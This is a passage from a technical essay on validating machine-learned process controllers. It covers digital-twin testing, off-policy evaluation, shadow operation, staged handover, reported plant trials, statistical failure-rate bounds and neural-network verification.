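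Amria and colleagues measure this with response gain, the ratio of the predicted effect of an input change to its actual effect. If raising the barrel setpoints makes the melt 6 degrees hotter and the model predicts 3, the gain is 0.5. The ideal is 1. A plant can get suitable data by deliberately varying its setpoints, though this produces some scrap. A good response gain is necessary for this kind of control but not sufficient. In the team's closed-loop tests, Chronos-2 controlled the homes better than a simple linear model did when two days of history were available, but worse when five were.

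Longer training can also make control worse. Pagadala (2026, *History, Adaptation, and Hidden Gain*) controlled a simulated population of nerve cells whose sensitivity to light was hidden from the controller. Extending training from 900 to 10,000 passes through the data lowered prediction error but raised tracking error at normal sensitivity from 1.3 to 1.9 Hz. A well-tuned proportional-integral controller had an error of 1.1 Hz. When Pagadala gave the network a running estimate of the sensitivity, longer training improved control instead. With much more noise in the process, these differences almost vanished.

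There is also evidence that more accurate models give better control. In simulations reported in *Deep Koopman Economic Model Predictive Control of a Pasteurisation Unit* (2025), a learned model predicted 45% more accurately than a conventional one and cut operating costs by 32%. *Indirect data-driven predictive control and the state-space predictor* (2026) found that predictors with more internal structure were generally better at both prediction and control, and that the differences tended to vanish as the training data grew. *Model predictive control for laser thermal processing* (2026) reported mixed results. A model with three to four times the one-step error of the model it was compared with failed to hold the temperature in the required window, but the prediction horizon that had scored best offline did not measurably improve control.

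It seems that large prediction errors usually spoil control, but small differences in error are a poor way to choose between models. Engineers can use prediction error to reject bad models, then choose among the rest by how well they control the plant.

### Training a model for its job

Lambert and colleagues tried weighting training data more heavily near the best path through the task. This helped when data were scarce, but it requires knowing the best path in advance. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) sorts the remedies proposed by then into a taxonomy.

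Amad and van der Schaar (2026), in *DT²*, train a digital twin to rank candidate policies correctly as well as to predict. They prove that if a twin cannot represent the real system exactly, training it to minimise one-step error will make it misrank some set of policies under some reward, though such a case may not arise in a particular plant. In their experiments, the new training more than halved the reward lost by choosing the wrong policy, but raised squared prediction error by 17%. The method estimates the correct order from recorded data, so poor records can still lead to a wrong ranking.

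The closest example to a factory is a simulated air separation plant that makes liquid nitrogen and saves money by using more electricity when it is cheap. In *End-to-End Reinforcement Learning of Koopman Models for eNMPC*, Mayfrank, Dernek and colleagues (2025) first fitted a model to data in the usual way. The resulting controller saved 1% of electricity cost and slightly violated an operating limit in 16.3% of time steps. They then adjusted the same model by reinforcement learning, rewarding savings and penalizing violations. In a three-day test, the new controller saved 2% and violated no limits. Only three of the five training runs brought a substantial improvement, and training and testing used the same simulator, so the model may have adapted to the simulator's errors as well as to the task. Checking whether such a result carries over to the real plant is part of validating the digital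 twin.

### Measuring the control

The most direct measure of control is tracking error, the gap between setpoint and measurement, but averaging it can hide large, brief errors. A melt that is 1 degree off for 100 minutes has the same root-mean-square error, 1 degree, as a melt that is 10 degrees off for one minute and on setpoint for the other 99. The mean absolute error is 1 degree for the first run and 0.1 degrees for the second, so the second looks ten times better by that measure, although it may be the one that produced scrap. Reporting the largest error as well avoids this problem.

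Averages can also leave out the worst runs. Liu and colleagues compute tracking error only from completed trials, and 6 of the neural network's 36 trials with a moving target ended early. Excluding these trials is sensible because a run that stops after two seconds isn't comparable with a full one, but the number of failures must then be reported with the average. Shi, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *From Forecasting to Feedback*, also report how long each run lasted. They trained policies for a tokamak in four learned simulators and tested them in a physics-based one. The policy from the most accurate simulator and the policy from a simulator with nearly twice the prediction error each completed five of six test conditions. In their worst conditions, the first lasted 43% of the test and the second 94%. The completion rate alone doesn't show this difference, though with one policy per simulator,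 luck may explain which policy did better.

Describing constraint violations takes at least three numbers: how often the process crosses a limit, how far and for how long. A pressure 1% over its limit for an hour calls for a different response from one 30% over for a second.

Actuator movement is the total change in the settings of valves, heaters or motors, calculated as the sum of |uₜ − uₜ₋₁| over all time steps. A policy can hold a temperature steady by moving a valve back and forth so much that the valve wears out. Pagadala's controller discourages this by adding a penalty of 2(u − uₜ₋₁)² to each candidate action. In the air separation plant, energy demand oscillated rapidly both before and after the extra training, but the savings and the number of violations don't measure this.

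### Process capability

For the product itself, factories commonly use the capability index Cpk. It is the distance from the process mean to the nearer specification limit, divided by three standard deviations. NIST's *What is Process Capability?* gives it as

Cpk = min[(USL − μ)/3σ, (μ − LSL)/3σ]

where USL and LSL are the upper and lower limits, μ is the mean and σ the standard deviation. Take a pipe whose wall must be between 9.9 and 10.1 mm thick, with a mean of 10.02 and a standard deviation of 0.02:

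(10.1 − 10.02)/0.06 = 1.33

(10.02 − 9.9)/0.06 = 2.00

Cpk is the smaller value, 1.33. If the thickness is normally distributed, about 32 measurements in a million will exceed the upper limit. Centring the process at 10.00 would raise Cpk to 1.67 without reducing the variation.

Rare excursions barely change Cpk. Suppose one measurement in 10,000 jumps to 10.3 mm because the policy makes a brief error on a new batch. The standard deviation hardly changes and Cpk falls only from 1.33 to 1.32, but the number of measurements out of tolerance roughly quadruples, from 32 to 132 per million. A sample of 100 would probably contain no excursion. A learned policy that works well on familiar material but badly on an occasional unfamiliar batch produces this pattern, so a plant should count excursions separately.

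Cpk also assumes a normal distribution. Suppose the wall thickness is never below 10.00 mm but has a long tail of higher values (an exponential distribution), with the same mean and standard deviation as before. Cpk is still 1.33, but 0.67% of measurements are now too thick, about 200 times as many as before. NIST lists substitutes based on percentiles, but they can give different results. One divides by half the total spread and gives 1.30, which looks acceptable. Another treats each side of the median separately and gives 0.94, which correctly indicates a problem.

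Finally, Cpk describes a stable process, and a plant that has just switched to a new policy may not be stable. According to iTeh Standards' summary, *ISO 22514-4:2016* reserves the word "capability" for stable processes, uses separate performance indices such as Ppk for the rest, and encourages reporting confidence intervals. By NIST's approximate formula, a Cpk of 1.33 from 100 independent measurements has a 95% interval of roughly 1.14 to 1.53. Gu and colleagues report that their learned policies improved an index of this kind by 10 to 25%, but a 10% gain would be hard to tell from chance with 100 measurements under each controller. Readings taken a second apart on an extruder are far from independent, so 100 of them contain much less information than 100 independent measurements.

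## What can simulation, plant records and trial runs show before a model takes over?

Engineers can measure tracking error and Cpk only on a running controller, and few plant managers would let an untested policy run a line, so the first evidence has to come from safer tests. Before their distillation-column trial at a plant that now belongs to ENEOS Materials, Yokogawa and the chemical company JSR trained the model in a simulator, then checked it against past operating data and finally against live data. They let it control the valves only after these checks. According to Yokogawa (2022), the whole project took 18 months, and the live run lasted 35 days.

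### Simulation

A simulated trial is only as reliable as the digital twin it runs on, so engineers first have to validate the twin by comparing it with the real machine on data they did not use to build it.

The usual way to test a twin is to feed it the recorded inputs from a later period, let it run without correction, and compare its outputs with the measurements. Correcting it during the test would hide errors that build up over time. For example, if an extruder's twin overestimates the melt's warming by 0.1 °C per minute, resetting it to the measured temperature every minute keeps its error within 0.1 °C, but after an hour without correction it may be 6 °C out. A policy that trains in the twin for an hour at a time would learn from those wrong temperatures.

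*The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated twin of the heating network at a research factory in Darmstadt. The network has two engines that produce both heat and electricity, a boiler and two heat stores. Over two days, the twin's totals were within 6% of the measured electricity and 5% of the measured gas. These results are respectable, but overestimates and underestimates can cancel in a total, and neither figure covers temperature. Several fitted parameters also ended up at the edge of their permitted ranges, a warning sign that they may have been compensating for a faulty measurement or for something missing from the twin.

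Another check is to run the plant's existing controller in the twin and compare the results with those from the real plant. In the Darmstadt twin, the existing rule-based controller fell short of the target temperature by 1.1 K, the same as on the real network. The learned policy fell short by 0.9 K in simulation but by 3.5 K on the real network. The comparison is rough because the simulation covered 90 days and the real test three, but it suggests that a twin can predict temperature accurately under the old controller and still be wrong about the new one. This is probably because the policy used the equipment differently. It kept one heat store permanently active, switching often between charging and discharging, and never used the second engine. A validation report should therefore state which actions it covers as well as which conditions.

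Testing a policy in the same digital twin it was trained in is partly circular. Training searches for actions that score well in that twin, so a high score there mostly confirms that the search worked. If the policy has learned to exploit an error in the twin, that error will also raise its test score.

A simulation test can catch programming errors and obvious instability. *State-Space Model-Enabled Reinforcement Learning for Magnetic Configuration Control on EXL-50U* (2026), a paper on tokamak control, lists removing obvious errors as one purpose of its simulation test. In the simulation, the policy kept the plasma within safe limits even with sensor noise and a 2-millisecond delay. The paper concludes that the policy is robust and suitable for the real device. That conclusion is too strong, because adding noise and delay doesn't test whether the simulator has the physics right.

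Varying the simulated machine itself helps. *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* (2026) tested a policy, unchanged, on the reconstructed plasma discharge it was trained on and on three others. The policy corrected the initial offset within 10 to 19 milliseconds in all four, but it overshot by about 6 mm in one and by more than 36 mm in two others. Testing on only one reconstruction would have missed this spread. For an extruder, engineers could randomly vary the melt's viscosity, the heater power and the sensor delay across 1,000 simulated runs, and count the runs that exceed 90% of the shutdown pressure.

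Varying a digital twin's parameters can't add a missing mechanism. If the twin doesn't model a filter, it won't show the filter clogging at any viscosity. A second simulator, built by other people from different equations, is more likely to include the filter. Shi and colleagues did something similar when they trained tokamak policies in learned simulators and tested them in a physics-based one. But two simulators may share errors. If engineers fitted both to data from the same faulty pressure sensor, the two may agree and both be wrong.

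Models lose varying amounts of performance when they move from simulation to a real machine. *Contraction Metric Based Safe Reinforcement Learning Force Control for a Hydraulic Actuator* (2026) compared a policy trained on the real actuator with one trained only in simulation. The two did about equally well on one test signal, but the policy trained on the real actuator had 12 to 14% less error on the other three.

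*A Safe and Efficient Control Strategy for a Weakly Instrumented Wheeled Loader* (2026) reports a policy that never ran on the machine during training. On the real loader, it followed a varying speed command with a root-mean-square error of 0.91 m/s, against 2.35 m/s for a PID controller. The transfer clearly worked, but the PID controller was a weak baseline. The command varied smoothly between 2 m/s forwards and 2 m/s backwards, so a loader that stood still would have had an error of 1.41 m/s. The PID controller did worse than that because it lagged the command by 3.8 seconds in a 12.6-second cycle.

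### Plant records

Most plants have years of records of what their present controllers did. The simplest way to use them is to feed the old readings to the new model and see what it would have done. Yokogawa and JSR used this method to check whether their model was stable and how it responded to problems. But the readings resulted from the old controller's actions, so a replay can't show what would have happened if the new model had been in control.

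Off-policy evaluation tries to estimate that from the same records. It is easiest to follow for a single decision. Let μ(a|s) be the probability that the old policy takes action a in state s, π(a|s) the same probability for the new policy, and r(s,a) the average reward. The new policy's expected reward in that state is

Σₐ π(a|s)·r(s,a) = Σₐ μ(a|s)·[π(a|s)/μ(a|s)]·r(s,a)

The right-hand side is an average over the old policy's actions, with each reward multiplied by the importance weight, which is the ratio in brackets. If the new policy takes an action twice as often as the old one did, each record of that action counts double.

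For a run of H steps, the probability of the whole run under the new policy is the probability of its starting state multiplied, at every step, by π(aₜ|sₜ) and by P(sₜ₊₁|sₜ,aₜ), the probability that the process responds as it did. Under the old policy the formula is the same with μ in place of π. Dividing one by the other cancels the starting state and all the P terms, because both policies would be running the same plant. What remains is

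w = ∏ₜ₌₁ᴴ π(aₜ|sₜ)/μ(aₜ|sₜ)

The cancellation means the method needs no model of the extruder, which is its main advantage. However, w is a product of the ratios at each step, so it can become very large. If the ratio is 1.2 at every step, the weight after 50 steps is 1.2⁵⁰, or about 9,100.

Suppose the new policy takes a certain action with probability 0.9 at every step, and the old policy took it with probability 0.75. The ratio of new to old probability is 1.2 for that action and 0.1/0.25 = 0.4 for the alternative, and a run's weight is the product of these ratios over all its steps. A run with the first action at all 50 steps has a weight of about 9,100, but the old policy would produce such a run only about once in 1.8 million. The most common kind of run has the first action at 38 steps and a weight of about 0.02. The estimate therefore depends on a few rare runs with very large weights.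 A common rule of thumb is to divide the number of runs by the average squared weight, which is 1.12⁵⁰ or about 289 here. By that rule, 1,000 recorded runs are equivalent to three or four runs under the new policy.

The Darmstadt policy acts every three minutes, so 50 steps cover only two and a half hours, while the electricity prices it should respond to follow a daily cycle. *Low Variance Off-policy Evaluation with State-based Importance Sampling* (2022) notes that, under some additional assumptions, the variance grows at least exponentially with the number of steps. *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018) gave this problem its name.

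One way to try to reduce the variance is to weight each reward only by the decisions made up to that point, since later decisions can't have affected it. *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (Liu, Bacon and Brunskill, 2019) found that this doesn't always work. *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* instead weights each state by how often the two policies would visit it, which avoids the long product. The review *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (Yin, Wang and Wang, 2025) shows that the squared error of such methods can grow with the square or cube of the run's length rather than exponentially, if the process has a limited number of states and the records cover them.

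However, estimating how often the new policy would visit a state requires estimating how the process responds to the policy's actions. Yin and colleagues point out that, in this simple setting, the best of these estimators is equivalent to building a model from the records and evaluating the new policy in it. That model is in effect another digital twin, and if it has the wrong form, collecting more records won't remove the resulting bias.

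No estimator can make up for actions missing from the records. A PID controller with fixed gains always responds the same way to the same readings and history, so μ is zero for every other action and calculating the weight would mean dividing by zero. Human operators vary more, but nobody knows the probability of each action, and operators may react to things the log doesn't contain, such as the smell of the melt.

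Well-run plants have the least informative records because they operate in a narrow range of conditions. Controllers hold every temperature near its setpoint, operators step in when something looks odd, and interlocks block the most dangerous combinations. A year of extruder data contains over 500,000 one-minute readings, but may include none with the barrel 10 degrees below its setpoint and the screw running fast. Without such readings, the records can't show what would happen if a policy ran the extruder that way.

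Deliberate changes to the setpoints also help here, as long as they are random. Suppose the software adds −2, 0 or +2 °C to a barrel setpoint every hour, each with a probability of one third. The old probabilities are then known exactly, and no single ratio can exceed 3. If a change stops affecting the pipe after three decisions, no weight has to exceed 27. This gives a usable estimate for a policy that chooses among the same three changes, but not for one that would add 10 °C.

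### Shadow operation

In shadow operation, the model receives live measurements and calculates its actions, but the software only logs them while the old controller runs the process. This costs little and can go on for months. It shows whether the data arrive in time, what the model does when a sensor drops out, and how often it calculates an action outside its limits. It also covers the current pellets and machine wear, which the old records do not.

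In a shadow run, the model's proposals don't affect the machine, so the log can't show how the model would respond to the results of its own actions. Suppose the melt takes ten minutes to respond to a change in barrel temperature, and the model raises the barrel setpoint by one degree every minute that the melt is too cold. If it controlled the line, it would add ten degrees before the first had any effect, and the melt would overshoot. In the shadow log, each proposal starts from the setpoint the old controller used, so the log shows a series of sensible one-degree proposals, all in the right direction.

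Disagreement between the model and the operators is also hard to interpret. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a customer story about the ENEOS Materials plant, staff recall that the model sometimes moved the valves in ways no person would have thought of. During the 35 days, several operators phoned to ask whether they could stop it. A shadow log would have recorded such moves as disagreements without showing whether they were clever or wrong. A log with no disagreements would not have shown that the model was useful either, because a model that copied the operators perfectly would have improved nothing.

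Policies with memory need extra care at takeover. An integral term running in shadow keeps adding up an error that its output cannot correct, much as in integral windup, and may make a huge correction when it goes live. Some learned policies carry an internal state from step to step, which may also reflect hours of control by an operator or another controller. Engineers should reset or realign the memory before the switch, and test the switch itself.

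### Staged handover

A model first affects the process at the advisory stage, as when operators at ENEOS Materials entered the model's valve settings by hand. This stage shows what the model's actions do, but only for the settings operators accept. Rejected settings remain untested, and the model may choose them again when it acts alone, so the plant should record them and the reasons for rejection. The timing also differs from automatic control, because a person who enters a setting every 15 minutes smooths out a policy that would otherwise change it every minute.

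At the next stage, the model may set setpoints within a narrow band. On the pipe line, this could mean 2 °C either side of the usual recipe for one shift, with a process engineer present. If the results meet criteria the plant fixed beforehand, the band widens to 5 °C for a week. A narrow band limits the damage, but it can also hide a fault. If the model's output is an increase of 8 °C and the limit cuts this to 2 °C, the line may run well because of the limit. Engineers should log both the model's original output and the setpoint applied, and postpone widening the band if the two often differ.

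A plant can also extend learned control one section at a time. At Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, Yokogawa (2025) introduced several cooperating learned controllers in three phases, until they controlled the core of the acid gas removal process. The earlier controllers need new tests at each phase, because a controller that worked well beside a PID loop may behave differently beside another learned controller.

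Google went through similar stages with its data-centre cooling. In 2016 it reported on a model that recommended settings to operators, and in 2018 it let a model control the cooling directly under the operators' supervision.

Continuous operation should last long enough to include the slowest regular changes, such as seasons and maintenance shutdowns. The old controller has to remain available throughout. At Darmstadt, the rule-based controller took over whenever the temperature in the middle of the buffer store left its permitted range, 45 to 85 °C during production, and the policy resumed once the temperature was back in range. The evaluation included these interventions, which reflects real operation. Because the result covers the policy and its fallback together, a plant that runs such a trial should also report how often the fallback was used.

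### Field trials

Yokogawa's trials tested direct control of working plants. The Darmstadt trial took place in a research factory, but its baseline is better defined.

| Trial | Duration | Baseline | Limits on the model | Result | Whose figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSR distillation column, 2022 | 35 days | Manual control, without figures | Existing interlocks; operators could stop the model | All product within specification | Yokogawa and JSR |
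| Same column, 2022–23 | Almost a year | Steam previously used to maintain the liquid level | As above | 40% less steam | Yokogawa and ENEOS Materials |
| Fadhili gas plant, 2025 | Not stated | Not stated | Safety functions of the existing control system | 10–15% less steam and amine (the absorbing liquid), about 5% less power | Yokogawa |
| Darmstadt heating network, reported in 2026 | 3 days | Rule-based controller with the same heat demand | Fixed set of actions; engines run for at least 3 hours; fallback outside temperature limits | Cost of 8.6 instead of 8.3 cents per kWh; larger temperature shortfall | The university researchers |

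The column separates butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, from substances that boil at similar temperatures. The model had to keep the liquid level steady with two valves while using as much waste heat as possible. Earlier attempts to automate the valves with conventional methods had failed, so skilled operators were the right baseline. The plant's staff say that the model keeps the level within 5% of the target and that they want to reduce this to about 2%.

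Thirty-five days without off-specification product is encouraging, but the strength of this evidence depends on how often the operators had produced any. If they had averaged one such incident every two months, they would have had about a 56% chance of going 35 days without one. The next section covers how long a clean record must be to provide much evidence about rare failures.

The steam saving is more informative. Yokogawa compares it with the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level, so the 40% may not apply to the column's total consumption, let alone the plant's. Because this is a before-and-after comparison, a change in feed or production rate could also account for part of the difference. Weather is a less likely explanation, because the test ran through winter and summer, with outside temperatures that differed by about 40 °C. The only accounts come from the vendor and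 its customer, and they don't give the amounts of steam. But ENEOS Materials presumably pays for the steam and has kept the model in service for years, so the saving is probably real, though its size is uncertain.

The claim that the model copes with changes to the plant has weaker support. The 2023 announcement says that the same model could stay in use after modifications during a maintenance shutdown. According to the later customer story, a new and more stable version began work in April 2022, after the scheduled shutdown that followed the 35-day test. The two accounts may refer to different shutdowns. If they refer to the same one, the column did well with a revised model, which is much weaker evidence for the claim than if it had done well with the old model unchanged.

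The only account of the Fadhili trial comes from the vendor. It quotes an Aramco executive on the company's plans for AI, but he doesn't confirm any of the figures, and the detailed evaluation was still under way at the time. The polymer-line results of Gu and colleagues also come from the company whose software was being tested. More trials of this kind will probably follow now that AI functions are standard in Yokogawa's main control system.

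The Darmstadt trial is the most instructive because the policy lost to the rules. In simulation it had cut the cost from 8.8 to 7.2 cents per kWh and done better than the rules on four of five measures. On the real network it was better only on carbon dioxide emissions, by about 1%. The simulation also underestimated how long the engines would run at a time under the policy. It predicted 4.4 hours, against 15.6 under the rules, which would have meant much more wear. The real figures were 10.8 and 11.2 hours. Lademann and colleagues caution that the two real runs began from different states, and three days is less than half of a weekly cycle of demand, so a longer trial might have turned out differently. Vendors are less likely than these researchers to publicise a disappointing result, because it could lose them sales, so the announced trials are probably better than average.

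A plant can get a more reliable answer by randomly assigning each day to either the policy or the old controller. The number of days needed depends mainly on the size of the effect. Suppose energy use per tonne varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 10%, and the days are independent. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 5% saving at the usual 5% significance level, the plant needs about 63 days with each controller, or four months in all. A 40% saving would show up within a few days. Switching also exposes both controllers about equally to slow changes, such as screw wear, whose effects a before-and-after comparison would wrongly attribute to the policy.

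## Can testing or proof establish a low failure rate?

The trial at ENEOS Materials ran for 35 days, or 840 hours, without off-specification product. A longer clean record would rule out lower failure rates.

### The bound from a clean record

Suppose failures happen independently, at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance of getting through T hours without one is e^(−λT). Setting this to 5% gives

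e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20)/T ≈ 3/T

If the true failure rate were above 3/T, the chance of running for T hours without a failure would be less than 5%, so 3/T is called the 95% upper limit on the rate. For the 840-hour trial, this limit is one failure in 280 hours, or about one every 12 days. The trial is therefore good evidence that failures don't happen weekly, but only weak evidence against monthly failures.

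Butler and Finelli (1993) point out in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that software can have a failure rate because its inputs are random, even though a program doesn't wear out and usually gives the same answer to the same input. If a program fails on a fraction p of its inputs and receives K inputs an hour, the probability of at least one failure in t hours is 1 − (1 − p)^(Kt). For small p this is almost exactly 1 − e^(−Kpt), so the hourly failure rate λ is Kp. A policy that acts every three minutes makes 20 decisions an hour, so to average no more than one failure in a million hours, it can make at most one bad decision in 20 million. This assumes that p stays constant, but drift can change it.

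The plant also has to define failure before it starts counting, because the same 840 hours could include many bad forecasts but no injuries. A failure that nobody notices is recorded as a success.

Where people could be injured, the safety integrity levels indicate roughly how low the failure rate must be. For safety functions that work continuously or have to act more than once a year, IEC 61508, the general functional safety standard, defines the levels by the average rate of dangerous failures. The last three columns show how much failure-free operation would be needed to demonstrate the upper limit of each level's range from operation alone.

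| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Clean hours needed | On one machine | On 200 machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 years | 2 months |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 342 years | 1.7 years |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,420 years | 17 years |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 300 million | 34,200 years | 171 years |

Showing a failure rate below one per million hours takes about 3 million hours of operation without a failure. That is 342 years of continuous running on one machine, or 1.7 years on 200 machines.

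Even a system ten times better than the target may not pass. If it fails on average once in 10 million hours, it has a 26% chance of failing at least once during the 3-million-hour test. A single failure raises the required test time to about 4.7 million hours.

### What pooling assumes

Adding up the hours of 200 extruders makes sense only if they all run the same version of the model, with the same limits around it, in similar conditions. The pooled limit of one failure in a million hours is an average over the fleet, and one line could be much worse. Each line has only 15,000 failure-free hours, which by itself supports a limit of one failure in 5,000 hours, or about one every seven months. If 199 lines process clean new polymer and the last processes recycled material, the hours from the 199 provide little evidence of how the model will perform on the last.

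Failures must also be independent, which is doubtful when the machines run identical software. If a supplier ships a contaminated batch to fifty plants in the same week, a policy that can't handle it may fail on fifty lines at once. If no such batch arrives during the trial, the 200 clean records all reflect the same piece of luck. Running many machines for 1.7 years also can't show how the policy performs with a screw in its tenth year.

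### Very low rates

Butler and Finelli of NASA consider a system that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour mission. Its mean time to failure has to be about 10 billion hours, so testing until the first failure would take 1.14 million years on average with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

Repairing faults as they appear takes too long to reach the target. In one reanalysed experiment, the probability that a program failed on a given input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 repairs, but the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. Running several separately written programs and voting on their outputs would help if the programs failed independently, but showing independence at such low failure rates also takes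 too much testing. Two policies trained on the same plant records are even less likely to fail independently.

Slow systems are an exception because engineers can test them faster than real time. An extruder policy that acts every three minutes makes 60 million decisions in 3 million hours, and a computer could run through them in 69 days at a tenth of a second each. In closed loop, however, a digital twin has to supply the inputs, so the test bounds the policy's failure rate only in the twin.

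*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. If someone knew nothing about the failure rate before testing and considered all rates equally plausible, then after T hours without failure, the probability of another t hours without failure is T/(T + t). A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of running for another 1,000. To be 99.9% sure of the next 1,000 hours, a tester would first need about a million hours without failure.

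Littlewood and Strigini (2011) say they wrote *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* because some safety-critical systems are required to fail less than once in a billion hours. Few factory systems need to be that reliable, but Littlewood concludes more generally in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the reliability anyone can claim on scientific grounds is "relatively modest". *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing most strongly at SIL 4, even though the standard recognises how hard it is to demonstrate very high reliability that way.

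A plant can often accept a much weaker claim about the model if something else prevents the injury. Suppose the barrel is allowed to rupture at most once in a million hours, and an independent pressure shutdown fails on one demand in 100. The policy can then be allowed to drive the pressure to the shutdown limit once in 10,000 hours. Demonstrating that rate takes 30,000 hours of operation without reaching the limit, which 20 lines accumulate in two months. The calculation is valid only if the policy's mistakes don't also make the shutdown more likely to fail, for example because both rely on the same pressure sensor.

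### What prior evidence is worth

Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it. They may have proved some of its properties, or run a very similar system for years. Bayesian statistics lets them use this knowledge to set an initial probability, which they then update as evidence comes in.

Say that before the test they are 90% sure that the policy fails at most once in 10 million hours, and they put the other 10% on its failing more than once in a million. Clean running counts against the second possibility. The odds in its favour start at 1 to 9 and, after T hours, are at most

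(1/9)·e^(−0.0000009·T)

The odds need to fall to 1 to 19 for the engineers to be 95% sure, which takes about 830,000 hours instead of 3 million. Together, 200 machines can accumulate 830,000 hours in less than six months.

The saving comes entirely from the initial 90% confidence. Had the engineers started at 50%, they would have needed 3.3 million hours, slightly more than the simple bound requires. The example also leaves out failure rates between the two it considers. If the 90% applied to a rate just below one in a million and the remaining 10% to a rate just above it, no realistic test could tell them apart. Littlewood and Strigini make the related objection that when the target is a million hours and the test lasts a thousand, nearly all the final confidence was already there at the start. The Bayesian reply is correct and can save a plant a lot of time, but somebody has to justify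 the initial 90% with evidence.

### What an update does to the hours

The hours a model ran before retraining don't automatically count towards the retrained model, and a strict calculation resets T to zero. This is because retraining may correct the answer to one input and spoil the answer to another.

Gu and colleagues retrain about 3.2 times per product per quarter, so a version lasts roughly four weeks, or 680 hours. Even if 200 lines ran the same version throughout, they would accumulate only about 137,000 hours before the next one. The upper limit on the failure rate would be one failure in 46,000 hours, which doesn't reach SIL 1. A plant that updates its models this often can never demonstrate a very low failure rate for any version by running it.

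The old hours still count for the parts that didn't change, such as the shutdown. They may also justify some initial confidence in the new model in a Bayesian calculation, if it behaves much like the old one. Alternatively, the plant can count versions instead of hours. If 50 successive versions each ran for four weeks without a failure, and the retraining procedure stayed the same, the 95% upper limit on the chance that the next version fails in its four weeks is about 6%. This limit describes the retraining procedure, and it may be more useful than one based on hours if the model is retrained often.

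### Proving limits on a network

A proof can cover every input in a given range, including combinations that have never occurred in the plant, whereas testing covers only the inputs that happen to occur. A proof also takes computing time rather than years of operation.

Neural networks are built from simple operations, so one can bound a very small one by hand. Take two inputs x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, and the output

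y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

where ReLU(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose y is a request for heat, which must never be negative.

Interval arithmetic works out the range of each part in turn. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies in [0, 2], and so does its ReLU. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies in [−1, 1], so its ReLU lies in [0, 1]. Subtracting the second range from the first gives [−1, 2]. The true range is [0, 2]. If x₁ is at least x₂, then y = (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂. Otherwise the second term is zero and y = x₁ + x₂. So y is never negative and the limit holds, but interval arithmetic can't prove it.

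The method fails because it treats the two terms as unrelated. An output of −1 would require x₁ + x₂ = 0 and x₁ − x₂ = 1, and no permitted inputs satisfy both equations.

A better method keeps track of the inputs by replacing each ReLU with straight lines above and below it. For z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is at most (z + 1)/2. Therefore

y ≥ (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 = 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5

which is never below −0.5. This is an improvement on −1, though still not enough. The remaining step is to split the problem according to the sign of x₁ − x₂. With the sign fixed, each ReLU is an ordinary linear expression, and the two cases give 2x₂ and x₁ + x₂, neither of which can be negative.

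Splitting always works in principle, but every ReLU whose sign is uncertain doubles the number of cases, so 50 of them give about 10¹⁵ cases. Practical tools use straight-line bounds to dismiss most cases early and split only when necessary. This approach, called branch and bound, was again the most successful in the main 2026 competition for such tools, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the regular track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples.

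Network size alone no longer prevents proof. The competition's networks ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million, and the winner proved all 18 properties of the largest. But those properties concern small changes to the pixels of particular images, whereas a plant needs a guarantee over its whole operating envelope. The competition's examples of that kind are much smaller. One set requires guarantees over a control system's whole bounded state space, with networks of 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and at most six state variables. Many industrial policies are also small, so the size of these examples is less of a concern.

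The tools can be wrong. NeuralSAT, which finished fourth, gave 94 answers that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. Many tools also prove results only for exact arithmetic, whereas the controller rounds its numbers. The difference can matter when an output is very close to a limit. Running two unrelated tools and proving the limit with some margin can protect a plant against these errors. Ladner and colleagues would eventually like to require proofs that a separate program can check.

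Another risk is that the proof covers a network that differs from the one in the PLC. Lopez-Miguel, Fernández Adiego and colleagues (2023), in *Verification of neural networks meets PLC code*, studied a small controller for a cooling tower at CERN's Large Hadron Collider. It has four hidden layers of eight neurons, and it chooses both the operating mode and the fan speed. Their verifier, nnenum, accepted only one output and couldn't handle the network's last operation, so they removed that operation and split the network in two. As a result, they couldn't check properties that involve both outputs, such as whether the fan stays between 60 and 100% in ventilation mode.

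They also applied PLCverif, which CERN developed to check PLC programs directly. It can check the complete code, including for faults such as numerical overflow that exist only in the implementation. The network was a preliminary version and, according to the same group's presentation *BE ICS activities*, had not yet been deployed.

A runtime guard that cuts off excessive values is simpler than a proof for enforcing an output limit like the fan's. Proof is more useful for properties that no such limit can enforce, such as the one on CERN's list that the tower should stay in ventilation mode if all the temperatures rise.

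### Following the closed loop

None of these proofs establishes what happens to the process. A policy may always request a permissible amount of heat and still overheat the melt by requesting it at the wrong time.

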